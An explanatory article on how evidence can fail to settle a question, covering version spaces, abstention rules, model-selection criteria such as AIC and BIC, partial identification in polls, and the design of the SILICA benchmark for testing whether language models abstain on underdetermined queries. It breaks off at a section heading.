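# Training language models to recognize and report when the evidence does not settle a question

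## What it means for evidence to underdetermine an answer

Evidence underdetermines a question when at least two answers are compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions. Language models often meet such questions, for example when a user leaves a number out of a problem, a document lacks the relevant page, or a data set fits two explanations equally well. A model can then abstain, which means declining to commit to an answer, or ask for the missing fact. It can also confabulate, which means giving a definite answer that the evidence does not support, usually by making an unstated assumption.

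*Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, opens with the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. Suppose the buyer took at least one of each and paid full price. Four baskets are possible: one orange with eight apples, two with six, three with four, and four with two. The evidence shows that the buyer did not take six oranges, but it does not settle how many the buyer did take. It does settle that the number of apples is even, because that is true of all four baskets, although the exact number is unknown. If the buyer adds that the bag held seven pieces of fruit, only the basket with three oranges and four apples remains, and every question about the count is settled.

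Xu and Guan (2026), in *SILICA*, a benchmark built on invented languages, turn this procedure into a definition. It begins with a hypothesis class H, the set of explanations allowed before anyone looks at the evidence E. Keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. What remains are the surviving hypotheses, also called the version space V(E). Then collect the answers that the survivors give to a query q:

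A(q, E) = { the answer of h to q, for every h in V(E) }

If this set has exactly one member, the evidence determines the query and the answer is identifiable. If it has two or more, the query is underdetermined. This depends on whether the survivors all give the same answer, not on how many there are, so four baskets can settle one question and leave another open.

A learner that sees only the class, the evidence and the query cannot guarantee the right answer to an underdetermined query. Xu and Guan prove this by considering two members of the class that fit the evidence but give different answers. The learner sees the same thing whichever one is true, so no way of replying is certain to be right in both cases. Using a larger model or a longer chain of reasoning does not change this.

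Whether the evidence settles a question also depends on which hypotheses are in the class. If the shop might sell five apples for $4, a basket of five apples and three oranges could also cost $10, so the total no longer settles whether the number of apples is even. If the class includes Descartes' all-powerful deceiving demon, sensory experience no longer determines whether there are rocks and trees. Xu and Guan state that their guarantee holds for the class they declare, not for all conceivable human languages. Outside such constructed cases, nobody gives the model a list of hypotheses, so a dispute over whether it should have abstained may really be about which explanations belong on the list.

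Pierre Duhem, a French physicist writing around the start of the twentieth century, argued that a hypothesis yields predictions only together with background assumptions, so a failed prediction does not show whether the hypothesis or one of the assumptions is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, supposed an eighth planet and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its own predicted orbit, they supposed another planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. W. V. O. Quine later extended Duhem's point to all knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem "holist" underdetermination and distinguishes it from "contrastive" underdetermination, in which one body of evidence supports rival theories. Xu and Guan's definition captures the contrastive sense.

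### Five things that resemble it

The recorded evidence can settle a question even when a model never learned the answer. For example, a register records a village's population at the last census, but a model whose training data lacked that register should admit that it does not know the figure. *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on abstention by Wen, Yao and colleagues, therefore treats the answerability of a query separately from the model's confidence in its own reply. This distinction depends on which evidence counts. If only what the model has stored counts, the census figure is underdetermined too. A test avoids this difficulty if its prompt includes all the relevant evidence.

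There are some questions nobody can answer, such as how many hairs Julius Caesar had on the day he died. The evidence underdetermines these permanently, whereas the count of oranges is open only until the receipt turns up. A reply that names the missing fact therefore helps the shopper's friend, who can go and ask, but not someone asking about Caesar.

A question can also lack a settled answer because its wording is ambiguous, even when the evidence is sufficient. "Where does the new fallout game take place?" has a definite answer once it is clear which game the asker means. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls doubt about the meaning denotational uncertainty and doubt about the answer, given a meaning, epistemic uncertainty. In its experiments with PaLM, a Google language model, the probabilities that the model assigned to its answers helped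 somewhat with epistemic uncertainty but could not detect denotational uncertainty. The best method for spotting ambiguous questions was right 58% of the time on a set where 53% were ambiguous, barely better than calling every question ambiguous. In *Who won the last elections?*, Huang (2025) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta, "When did we become a unified country?", and the model took "we" to be the United States. The general definition can cover such cases if the hypothesis class includes the asker's possible meanings, but the remedy is then to ask the user a question rather than search for more data.

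A question with a false premise is a different case. "Which of the six oranges was the ripest?" has no correct answer, because no basket consistent with the evidence holds six oranges. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions about images and documents, groups questions with no valid answer together with questions that have several equally defensible answers, on the grounds that both warrant abstention. This is reasonable for scoring, but it hides a difference between them. Replying "there is not enough information" to the question about the six oranges would be a mistake, since there is enough information to correct the person asking.

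Randomness is probably the hardest thing to distinguish from underdetermination, because it also lowers confidence. If a coin is known to be fair, only one hypothesis fits the evidence, and the question "what is the probability of heads?" has a single answer, one half. Yet nobody can call the next flip with more than 50% confidence, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that no further context or training data would improve on that. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. Now suppose the coin comes from a drawer in which half the coins land heads 40% of the time and half land heads 60% of the time. The chance of heads on the first flip is still 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, but two hypotheses about the coin fit the evidence, and more flips can help distinguish them. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the odds favor the 60% coin by about 3,300 to 1.

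We therefore cannot tell from a stated confidence of 50% whether any evidence is missing. High confidence doesn't mean that the evidence settles the answer either. If nine out of ten such shoppers bought exactly three oranges, "three" would probably be right, but the $10 would still fit three other baskets.

A hundred flips make the 40% coin a very poor fit but don't strictly eliminate it, so with noisy data "surviving" has to mean something like "fitting about as well as the best", which is how statisticians rank competing models. Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance also depends on the hypotheses being considered, as does whether an answer counts as underdetermined. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that a coin toss becomes predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

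### Rules for answering and abstaining

Work on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back to the 1950s, and the field is now called selective prediction. Its two basic measures are coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those answers. A system can always reach zero risk by answering nothing, so neither measure means much without the other.

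*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to an agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that answers clinical questions by querying a hospital database. With the filter, coverage (the share of questions answered) fell from 84% to 55%, and selective risk (the error rate among those answers) fell from 46% to 31%. Neither figure measures how the agent treats questions that the database cannot settle. The false certainty rate does, because it is the share of these underdetermined questions that receive a definite answer.

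*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives an exact rule for data without noise, called the consistent selective strategy. A classifier using this rule answers where all hypotheses consistent with the training data agree, and abstains everywhere else. Its selective risk is zero because the true hypothesis is one of these, so every answer matches it. No other rule that guarantees zero risk can have higher coverage. If a rule also answered a question on which two consistent hypotheses disagree, the true hypothesis could be the one that contradicts its answer, so the rule could not guarantee zero risk.

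Such a strict rule can still answer most cases when the class of hypotheses is finite. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove a lower bound on coverage that rises with the number of training examples. With 16 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, their formula gives a coverage of at least 98.6%, with 95% probability. For infinite classes, coverage can fall to zero. Even for classifiers that draw a straight line between two groups of points, they construct a case in which any rule that ensures zero risk must reject everything. The strategy also assumes that the data contain no errors and that the class contains the true hypothesis. Most practical systems instead set a cutoff on a confidence score.

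The classic rule for a cutoff comes from C. K. Chow, who studied the tradeoff between errors and rejections in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer that has probability p of being right then earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when

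p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 1 the threshold is 0.5, with L = 4 it is 0.8, and with L = 9 it is 0.9. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) explain in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that Chow's version assigns a loss to abstaining, and the classifier abstains when the expected loss from answering is higher. If the loss is 1 for an error and 1/(1 + L) for abstaining, both versions have the same threshold.

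If the four baskets are equally likely, any guess at the number of oranges has a one in four chance of being right, so by the same formula guessing beats abstaining whenever L is below one third. With no penalty, guessing is never worse than abstaining. Scoring can also reward abstaining. In the scheme that Song and colleagues use, abstaining on an unanswerable question earns a full point. If the chance that a question is unanswerable is u, abstaining earns u points on average and the threshold rises to (L + u)/(1 + L). For L = 4 and u = 0.1, the threshold is 0.82 instead of 0.8.

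Chow's rule and the rule of El-Yaniv and Wiener can disagree. At L = 9, an answer with a 95% chance of being right passes Chow's threshold, but El-Yaniv and Wiener's rule rejects it if any surviving hypothesis contradicts it. This conflict matters in practice once a prompt states the penalty for an error.

Chow's rule needs the true value of p, but a model has only an estimate. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, cautions that the incentive does not ensure that the model knows its probability of success. The rule requires calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the model is right. Of the answers given with 80% confidence, for example, 80% should be correct. One common test, which Cole and colleagues use, sorts answers by confidence into ten equal groups and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across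 the groups.

Poor calibration lowers a model's score sharply when the penalty L for a wrong answer is large. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer at L = 4 and lose a point per question on average. Song and colleagues measured a similar effect at L = 9, where their unfiltered agent averaged −3.02 points and a system that refused every question would have averaged +0.03. But good calibration is not enough. A model that is right on 60% of questions and reports 60% confidence on each of them is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which questions to skip.

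### How training enters

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. They then use supervised fine-tuning to make example replies more probable. If the examples never include "the information is insufficient", this stage does little to teach the model to write it. In the studies that Wen and colleagues survey, adding such examples helped, but in some of them the models also began to refuse questions they could have answered.

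In reinforcement learning, the next stage, the model produces its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers rely on this stage to build reasoning models, which write intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, before the final answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During the model's training on mathematics and code, a correct solution received a reward of 1 and anything else received zero, as Science News reported in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. In Chow's terms, L = 0, so an abstention receives the same reward as a wrong answer, while a lucky guess receives the full reward.

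A common algorithm for this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the model writes a group of replies, and GRPO compares each reply with the others in its group. The advantage of a reply, the number that decides how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

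If one of four replies is correct, two are wrong and one abstains, and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct reply gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the other three get about −0.58 each, so training discourages the abstention as much as the errors. Changing the rewards can separate abstentions from errors, but only if the group contains different kinds of reply. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that when all replies in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So if a model always confabulates on an underdetermined question, training on that question won't push it towards abstaining, even with a reward that favors abstention, until one of its sampled replies abstains.

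## Statistical models that fit the same data about equally well

Noisy data, such as the coin flips, rarely rule out a hypothesis completely. Statisticians have therefore developed several ways to report that the data do not single out one explanation, and a language model that analyzes data needs these methods too.

A statistical model is usually a short formula with a few adjustable numbers, called parameters. Suppose a researcher spreads between 0 and 100 kilograms of fertilizer per hectare on 200 plots of wheat and weighs each harvest. Three models might describe the results. In the flat model, fertilizer makes no difference. In the line model, the harvest increases steadily with the dose. In the plateau model, the harvest increases until the dose reaches a threshold, estimated from the data at about 80 kilograms per hectare, and then levels off.

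### Weighing fit against complexity

The likelihood L of a model is, roughly, the probability that it gives to the observed data when its parameters take their best-fitting values. The plateau model can imitate the line by leveling off only after the highest dose, so its likelihood is never lower, even if the extra parameter fits nothing but noise. The two most common criteria therefore add a penalty for each parameter. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, give them as

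AIC = −2 log L + 2K

BIC = −2 log L + K log n

K is the number of parameters, including the size of the noise, and n is the number of observations. Lower scores are better. AIC, Akaike's information criterion, estimates how much information a model loses as an approximation of reality, apart from a constant that is the same for all models. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, is an approximate measure of how probable each model is. When n is less than about 40 times K, Burnham and Anderson recommend adding 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1) to AIC. With 200 plots and at most four parameters, this correction isn't needed.

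A single AIC value means nothing, because it contains an arbitrary constant. Only the difference Δ between a model's AIC and the lowest AIC counts. These differences give the Akaike weights, which add up to 1:

weight of model i = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all models

Suppose the line has the lowest AIC, the plateau's AIC is 0.6 higher and the flat model's is 5.0 higher. Then exp(−Δ/2) is 1 for the line, 0.741 for the plateau and 0.082 for the flat model. Dividing each by their sum, 1.823, gives weights of 0.549, 0.406 and 0.045.

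| | Line | Plateau | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (K) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| −2 log L | 200.0 | 198.6 | 207.0 |
| AIC | 206.0 | 206.6 | 211.0 |
| Akaike weight | 0.549 | 0.406 | 0.045 |
| BIC | 215.9 | 219.8 | 217.6 |
| Probability from BIC, equal priors | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Does 60 kg yield more than 20 kg? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would 150 kg yield more than 100 kg? | Yes | No | No |

Burnham and Anderson interpret a weight as the probability that the model is the best approximation in the set. By that interpretation, the line is only 1.35 times as likely as the plateau to be the best approximation, and another 200 plots could easily reverse their order. By Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb, a model with a difference of up to 2 has substantial support, one between 4 and 7 has considerably less, and one above 10 has essentially none.

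A Bayes factor compares two models by dividing the probability that one gives to the data by the probability that the other gives. Each probability is an average over all the parameter values that the model allows, not just the best-fitting ones. Such averages can be hard to compute, but BIC supplies an approximation:

Bayes factor of model i over model j ≈ exp((BICⱼ − BICᵢ)/2)

This comes to about 7 for the line over the plateau and 2.3 for the line over the flat model. To turn these ratios into probabilities, an analyst also needs priors, the probabilities of the models before seeing the data. Equal priors give the figures in the table. Priors of one half for the flat model and a quarter for each of the others give 0.43 for flat, 0.50 for the line and 0.07 for the plateau. *And Quiet Does Not Flow the Don* (2026) uses a refined version of this method to compare three accounts of who wrote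 a disputed Russian novel, and the calculation works with any priors.

### An unsettled model can still give a settled answer

If we set aside the flat model, the line and the plateau both imply that 60 kilograms of fertilizer would yield more than 20 kilograms would, so the answer to that question is identifiable even though the model is not. They disagree about whether 150 kilograms would yield more than 100. As with the four baskets, someone can abstain on which model is right and still answer some questions.

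Excluding the flat model needs a justification, however, because a difference of 5.0 leaves it with some support and the answer to the first question is reversed under it. The answer "Yes, 60 beats 20" has 95% of the Akaike weight but only 73% of the BIC probability with equal priors. That answer is well supported, but it is strictly settled only if the flat model is excluded.

Another option is to average the models' predictions by weight. If the line predicts an extra 0.6 tonnes from raising the dose to 150 kilograms, and the other two models predict no gain, the average is 0.549 × 0.6 ≈ 0.33 tonnes. Averaging tends to reduce errors. Burnham and Anderson simulated data patterned on body measurements of 252 men and fitted all 8,192 combinations of 13 variables to each sample. Averaged predictions had a mean squared error 3% to 27% lower than predictions from the single best model. But none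 of the three fertilizer models predicts a gain of 0.33 tonnes, and a farmer who hears only that number won't know that each model predicts either 0.6 tonnes or no gain.

### Reporting a set of models

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, replace the single winner with a set, much as a confidence interval replaces a single estimate. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start with all the candidate models, a measure of loss such as squared forecast error, and an error rate α, for example 10%.
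2. Test the hypothesis that all the remaining models have the same expected loss.
3. If the test does not reject that hypothesis, stop and report every remaining model.
4. If the test rejects it, remove the model whose loss is furthest above the group's average, measured against the uncertainty in that gap, and return to step 2.

The method resamples the data many times to estimate how large a gap chance alone would produce. In large samples, the final set contains the best model, or all the models that tie for best, with probability at least 1 − α. With enough data, the procedure removes the worse models first, so it can remove a best model only if the test wrongly rejects equality among the best models, which happens with probability at most α. Errors do not accumulate over rounds because the procedure stops the first time the test fails to reject equality.

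Each model also gets a p-value, which is the largest from any test up to and including the round that would remove it. Suppose the first five tests have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07. At α = 5%, the procedure removes four models and keeps the rest. The test that removes the third model has a p-value of 0.02, but the model's p-value is 0.04, because at any α below 0.04 the procedure would have stopped before the third test. As with ordinary p-values, a model's p-value is not the probability that the model is the best.

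Hansen and colleagues applied the method to 25 equations for the interest rate set by the US Federal Reserve, using quarterly data from 1979 to 2006. Depending on the criterion, 10 to 13 equations remained at α = 10%. All of them included the previous quarter's interest rate, but they differed in whether they measured economic activity by output, unemployment or labor costs. As in the fertilizer example, the data settled only part of the question, since they supported including the previous rate but didn't show which measure of activity to use.

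The size of the set also depends on how informative the data are. Hansen and colleagues compared inflation forecasts over two periods. Few forecasting models stayed in the set for 1970 to 1983, when inflation swung widely, but almost all did for 1984 to 1996, when it was calm. The model that used last month's inflation rate as its forecast was excluded in both periods. A model stays in the set until the data show that it is worse than another, so a model in the set is not necessarily good.

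Machine learning has a similar idea with a simpler definition. Breiman (2001) used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many different models fit the same data about equally well, after a film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same facts. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may fit within 1% of the best while differing in which variables they treat as important. When Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

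Later work turned this into a formal definition. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), the Rashomon set contains every model f in a class F whose loss on the data is close to the lowest:

R = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + θ }

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains that θ = 0.01 admits every model within 1% of the best model's accuracy. If the data are noise-free, θ = 0, and some model in the class fits perfectly, then R, the set of admitted models, is exactly the version space. With noise, models in R can disagree on many cases even when θ is small. On 1,000 yes-or-no cases, a model with 100 errors and one with 110 give opposite answers on 210 cases if they never err on the same one.

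Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that computers can now list every good sparse decision tree for a data set, so an analyst can check directly whether they all give the same answer. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) examines how much a given variable matters across all the models in a class that predict well.

Researchers differ on what to do when good models disagree about a particular case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical prediction, recommends answering only when all the models agree and passing the other cases to a human. The answers can still be wrong, because several models can agree and all be mistaken, as *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) points out. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity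 for the Rashomon Set*, instead correct the models until they disagree less, for example by using separate validation data to find and fix biases near the case in question. That makes sense when the data can reveal biases in some of the models, but if no data bear on the disagreement, forcing the models to agree would only hide it.

### When more data would not help

Models can tie because there are too few observations. In the fertilizer trial, the plateau model's −2 log L is 1.4 lower than the line's. If the plateau model kept the same advantage per plot over 2,000 plots, the gap would be 14, and its AIC would be 12 lower than the line's after the penalty for its extra parameter, which is enough to break the tie.

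A plateau that begins only at 120 kilograms makes exactly the same predictions as the line for doses up to 100, so a million more plots in that range could not distinguish the two. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the earlier problem statistical imprecision and this one an identification problem. The economist Tjalling Koopmans drew the distinction in 1949 by imagining that the researcher already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, as if the sample were infinite. Any question still open at that point is an identification problem, and only a different kind of data or a further assumption can resolve it.

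*Computational Identifiability* (Bynum, Ranganath and Cho, 2026) applies the same idea to causal questions. A question is identifiable if any two models that imply the same distribution of the observed variables also give the same answer to it. Different causal graphs can imply the same correlations, so causal questions are often not identifiable. Because real samples are finite, Bynum and colleagues also propose a practical version, in which a question is identifiable if a computer search can find a method that gets within a chosen margin of the answer with a chosen probability.

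Careless use of AIC and BIC can create false confidence when the data cannot distinguish between models. The line and the late plateau have identical likelihoods, but the late plateau has one more parameter. Its AIC is therefore always 2 higher, which gives the line 73% of the weight between the two. BIC can mislead even more because its penalty grows with the number of plots, n. It gives an approximate Bayes factor in favor of the line equal to the square root of n, about 14 with 200 plots and 141 with 20,000, although none of those plots helps distinguish the two models. An exact Bayes factor would stay at 1 if both models had the same priors for the parameters they share. The approximation fails because it assumes that the data determine every parameter, and these data provide no information about where the late plateau begins.

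### Bounds in place of a single number

Missing answers in a survey create an identification problem that is easy to work through. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people a yes-or-no question, 600 reply, and 420 of those say yes. Let u be the unknown share of the other 400 who would have said yes. Then the share of yes among all 1,000 is

0.70 × 0.60 + u × 0.40 = 0.42 + 0.40u

Since u can be anything from 0 to 1, the true share lies between 42% and 82%. We therefore know that over 40% would say yes, but not whether a majority would. Econometricians call such a quantity partially identified, because the evidence only narrows it to a range. Manski has developed this approach since 1989.

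If the 1,000 people are a random sample from a larger population, there is also sampling error. The lower end of the range has a 95% margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it could be 39%, and the sample doesn't quite settle whether the population figure is over 40%. With 10,000 people and the same proportions, the margin falls to about 1 point, and the sample supports "over 40%". The range would still run from about 42% to 82%.

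The usual practice is to report 70%, the share of yes answers among those who replied. This assumes that the people who did not reply would have answered like those who did. To conclude that a majority would say yes, we need only the much weaker assumption that at least 81 of the 400 who did not reply, or just over one in five, would have said yes. A reader might accept this assumption while rejecting the one behind the 70%.

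The gap can be far larger in real polls. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) reexamined a New York Times/Siena College poll from summer 2024, in which 1,532 of the more than 113,000 voters called responded. Excluding undecided voters, the conventional estimate of Donald Trump's support was 54.4%, plus or minus 2.5 points. With no assumption about the 98.6% who did not respond, the estimate was 50.1%, plus or minus 49.3. (The 49.3 is the largest possible typical error from sampling and nonresponse combined, not a 95% margin.) If between 30% and 70% of nonrespondents favored Trump, the margin fell to 19.7. If his support among nonrespondents was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate was 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1.

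### What a good report contains

These methods suggest that when the evidence does not settle a question, a report should list all the surviving answers. Naming only the best model would have hidden the dispute over 150 kilograms of fertilizer. The report should also give any weights the answers have, since a split of 55 to 45 calls for a different decision than one of 95 to 5. It must state its assumptions too, because in the poll they changed the margin from 49.3 points to 5.1. It should also describe what would separate the remaining answers, so that the reader knows whether to collect more of the same data or a different kind.

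For the fertilizer, such a report might read: "Sixty kilograms of fertilizer probably gives a higher yield than 20. The two models that imply this have 95% of the Akaike weight, but only 73% of the probability under BIC with equal priors. The data do not settle whether 150 kilograms would yield more than 100, though the odds are about 55 to 45 that it would. Both answers assume that one of three simple shapes is roughly right, even at doses nobody has tried. A few plots at 150 kilograms would test whether that dose yields more than 100."

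The survey report would look different, because the replies don't show which values between 42% and 82% are more likely. The report shouldn't call 62% the most likely value just because it is the midpoint. It can say that a majority depends on at least 81 of the 400 nonrespondents, and that calling some of them again would narrow the range.

### Objections and replies

All these methods compare only the models that someone supplied. If all three fertilizer models are badly wrong, their weights still add up to 1. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure does not assess models outside the initial collection, and Burnham and Anderson say the same of Akaike weights. An analyst can partly address this by checking whether even the best model fits the data in absolute terms. If the harvest falls sharply at the highest doses, none of the three models will reproduce the drop, which will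 show that the list is incomplete. Burnham and Anderson also want the candidates to come from knowledge of the subject, with new ones added as the science develops. But no check on past data can reveal a missing model that fits them just as well and differs only in its prediction for 150 kilograms, so a report can name only the models the analyst considered.

Cut-offs are conventions too. An AIC difference of 2 has no special significance, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the Rashomon threshold θ as one the practitioner may set. The α in a model confidence set has a definite meaning, since it limits how often the procedure discards a best model, but choosing 10% over 5% is still arbitrary. The practical remedy is to move the cut-off and see whether the answer changes. "Sixty beats 20" holds for any AIC cut-off from 0.6 up to 5.0 and becomes contested only when the cut-off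 is high enough to include the flat model again. The answer about 150 kilograms is contested as soon as the cut-off reaches 0.6.

The criteria can also select different models. In an example from *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), with data drawn from four overlapping clusters, BIC selects four clusters and AIC selects five. *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that Akaike weights implicitly favor complex models. The fertilizer example supports this, because the BIC formula would produce the Akaike weights only with priors of 81% on the plateau, 16% on the line and 3% on the flat model. Burnham and Anderson had already accepted that AIC implies such priors, but argued that equal priors are not neutral either, because they suit situations in which a few large effects explain everything. In their simulation, BIC predicted better when one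 or two variables mattered, and AIC with its small-sample correction predicted better when many variables had effects of gradually decreasing size.

Neither criterion is right for every purpose. *A likelihood-based Bayesian inference framework* (2025) tested the two on simulated tracks of moving particles or organisms and recommends computing both. It concludes that if they disagree, they probably cannot reliably select one model.

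Some people break a tie by choosing the simplest model, and there is a good case for doing this in prediction, because extra parameters fit noise. Rudin found that complex methods did no better than a simple one at predicting manhole fires in New York from very noisy records. But Manski knows of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. The line model's simplicity is therefore a reason to use it for doses between 0 and 100 kilograms, but it isn't evidence of what happens at 150.

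Critics also complain that worst-case bounds are often too wide to use. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such bounds on the effect of a treatment often include zero, so they can't show whether it helps or harms. Manski replies that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible, which he calls the law of decreasing credibility. A wide range shows how much of a precise estimate came from the assumptions, and an analyst can then add them one at a time, as Dominitz and Manski did with the poll. This seems right, but someone who has to act today also needs a rule for making decisions, and can act on a best guess without calling the question settled.

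### Evidence from language models

Even in 2025 and 2026, few studies appear to test whether language models recognize when statistical models fit the same data about equally well. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), a related study, uses AI agents to search for better models of human judgment and compares the winning models with the starting ones by AIC, BIC and Bayes factors. It warns against interpreting small differences in fit, because some of the Bayes factor estimates rest on an effective sample size as low as 1. The warning is right, but the comparison does not test whether an agent would have raised it unprompted.

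Researchers have more evidence on using agreement between language models to decide when to answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) put questions to a panel of four language models from different families and accepted an answer only if all four gave it. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of problems and right on 99.5% of those. On the harder OlympiadBench, it was unanimous on 53% and right on 92.5% of those, compared with 73% accuracy when answering every problem.

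On two other benchmarks, unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time (GPQA, graduate-level science questions) and 70% of the time (MMLU-Pro, questions on many subjects). The study attributes this ceiling to errors that the models share. All these questions have known answers, so the results measure how well agreement predicts accuracy, not how well the panel detects underdetermined questions. Four language models can all make the same unstated assumption. El-Yaniv and Wiener's guarantee of zero errors requires agreement among all the hypotheses that fit the data, and agreement among four models does not ensure that.

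## SILICA: invented languages with provable answers

Proving that the evidence settles a question requires checking every hypothesis that fits it, so there must be few enough hypotheses to check. SILICA, the benchmark that Xu and Guan published on November 30, 2026, meets this requirement by using small invented languages. Each of its 12,288 prompts describes one such language, states some facts about it and asks a question, and the model must either answer or abstain. For each prompt, a program has checked every language that fits the facts to determine whether they all give the same answer, which they do in exactly half of the prompts.

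### One language, two questions

The languages differ in eight features with two possible values each, which makes 2⁸ = 256 languages. These are the features in the example that Xu and Guan work through:

| Feature | Possible values | After the rule and three facts |
|---|---|---|
| "helu" and "vuga" | fox and owl, or the reverse | "helu" means fox |
| "kuri" and "reze" | dog and bear, or the reverse | "reze" means dog (given) |
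| "levu" and "bati" | see and help, or the reverse | "levu" means see (given) |
| "pudo" and "gisu" | red and blue, or the reverse | "pudo" means red (given) |
| Word order | subject first or verb first | open |
| Order of the remaining words | two variants | open |
| Case endings | the subject of "sleep" is marked like the one who sees, or like the one seen | open |
| Verb ending | shows the number of the agent, or does not | open |

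The prompt also contains a rule that excludes half of the languages, leaving 128 as the hypothesis class. Each of the three dictionary facts then halves the number again, to 64, 32 and finally 16.

The word "helu" appears in none of the three facts, but its meaning follows from the rule, which is a long logical formula. A simplified version is: "If 'levu' means see, then 'helu' means fox. Otherwise, the subject comes first." Since "levu" does mean see, the rule fixes the meaning of "helu" and does not determine word order. "Helu" means fox in all 16 surviving languages, but eight put the subject first and eight put the verb first. From the same evidence, a model should therefore answer "fox" when asked what "helu" means and abstain when asked about word order. If "levu" had meant help, the simplified rule would have settled the word order and left the meaning of "helu" open.

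The benchmark's generator picks one hidden language as the true one, and in this example that language puts the subject first. A model that replies "subject first" still gets no credit, because eight other languages that put the verb first also fit everything the model was shown.

### Keeping out shortcuts

Two earlier designs failed because they let a model score well without working out what the evidence implied. In the first, a shortcut that ignored the values in the evidence was right 93.05% of the time. In the second, a model could tell whether to answer from the number of languages still consistent with the evidence. Evidence that leaves fewer hypotheses usually settles more questions.

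The final design removes the second clue by making every prompt start with 128 languages and end with 16. To block the first kind of shortcut, every combination of rule and facts appears with two queries that require opposite actions. A shortcut that ignores the query leads to the same action on both, so it is right on exactly one. The prompts come in groups of eight, which combine four sets of facts with the same two queries. Two of the sets settle the first query and the other two settle the second, so a shortcut that looks only at the query, such as "answer questions about words, abstain on questions about grammar", is also right half the time.

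Xu and Guan tested this with simple programs. One was given the rule and the facts but not the query, and others learned from the words or characters in the prompt. All chose the correct action in exactly 50% of cases. The most informative check used a classifier that was given the values of the three revealed features, the type of rule and which of the two queries it faced. It also scored 50%. When Xu and Guan told it whether the rule's condition was true, it scored 100%. It had lacked only the result of applying the rule to the facts, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

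A test that no shortcut can solve could also be unsolvable, for example if the prompt left out something essential. To rule this out, Xu and Guan wrote a solver that reads only the text a model receives. It solved all 12,288 prompts.

### Measuring the decision separately from the answer

Three rates describe how a model decides:

- Answer recall is the share of settled queries that the model answers, whether rightly or wrongly.
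- The false certainty rate, as before, is the share of underdetermined queries that it answers.
- Abstention recall is the share of underdetermined queries on which it abstains.

The central measure is the difference between the first two:

decision signal = answer recall − false certainty rate

A perfect model has a signal of 1. A model that answers a random 70% of queries has an answer recall and a false certainty rate of 0.7 each, so its signal is zero. The signal is also zero for any other fixed rate, including 0% and 100%. If every reply is in the required format, balanced decision accuracy (the average of answer recall and abstention recall) equals 0.5 plus half the signal, so it contains the same information.

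Balanced joint accuracy also requires the answers to be right. It averages the share of settled queries answered correctly and the share of underdetermined queries on which the model abstains. The score needs careful interpretation because a model can double it by switching from one useless strategy to another. Always guessing between the two possible values scores (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, while always abstaining scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50.

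The strictest measure counts a group only if the model gets all eight of the group's prompts right. A model that guessed every answer would get at most about one group in 4,000 fully right.

### Larger models abstained more but decided no better

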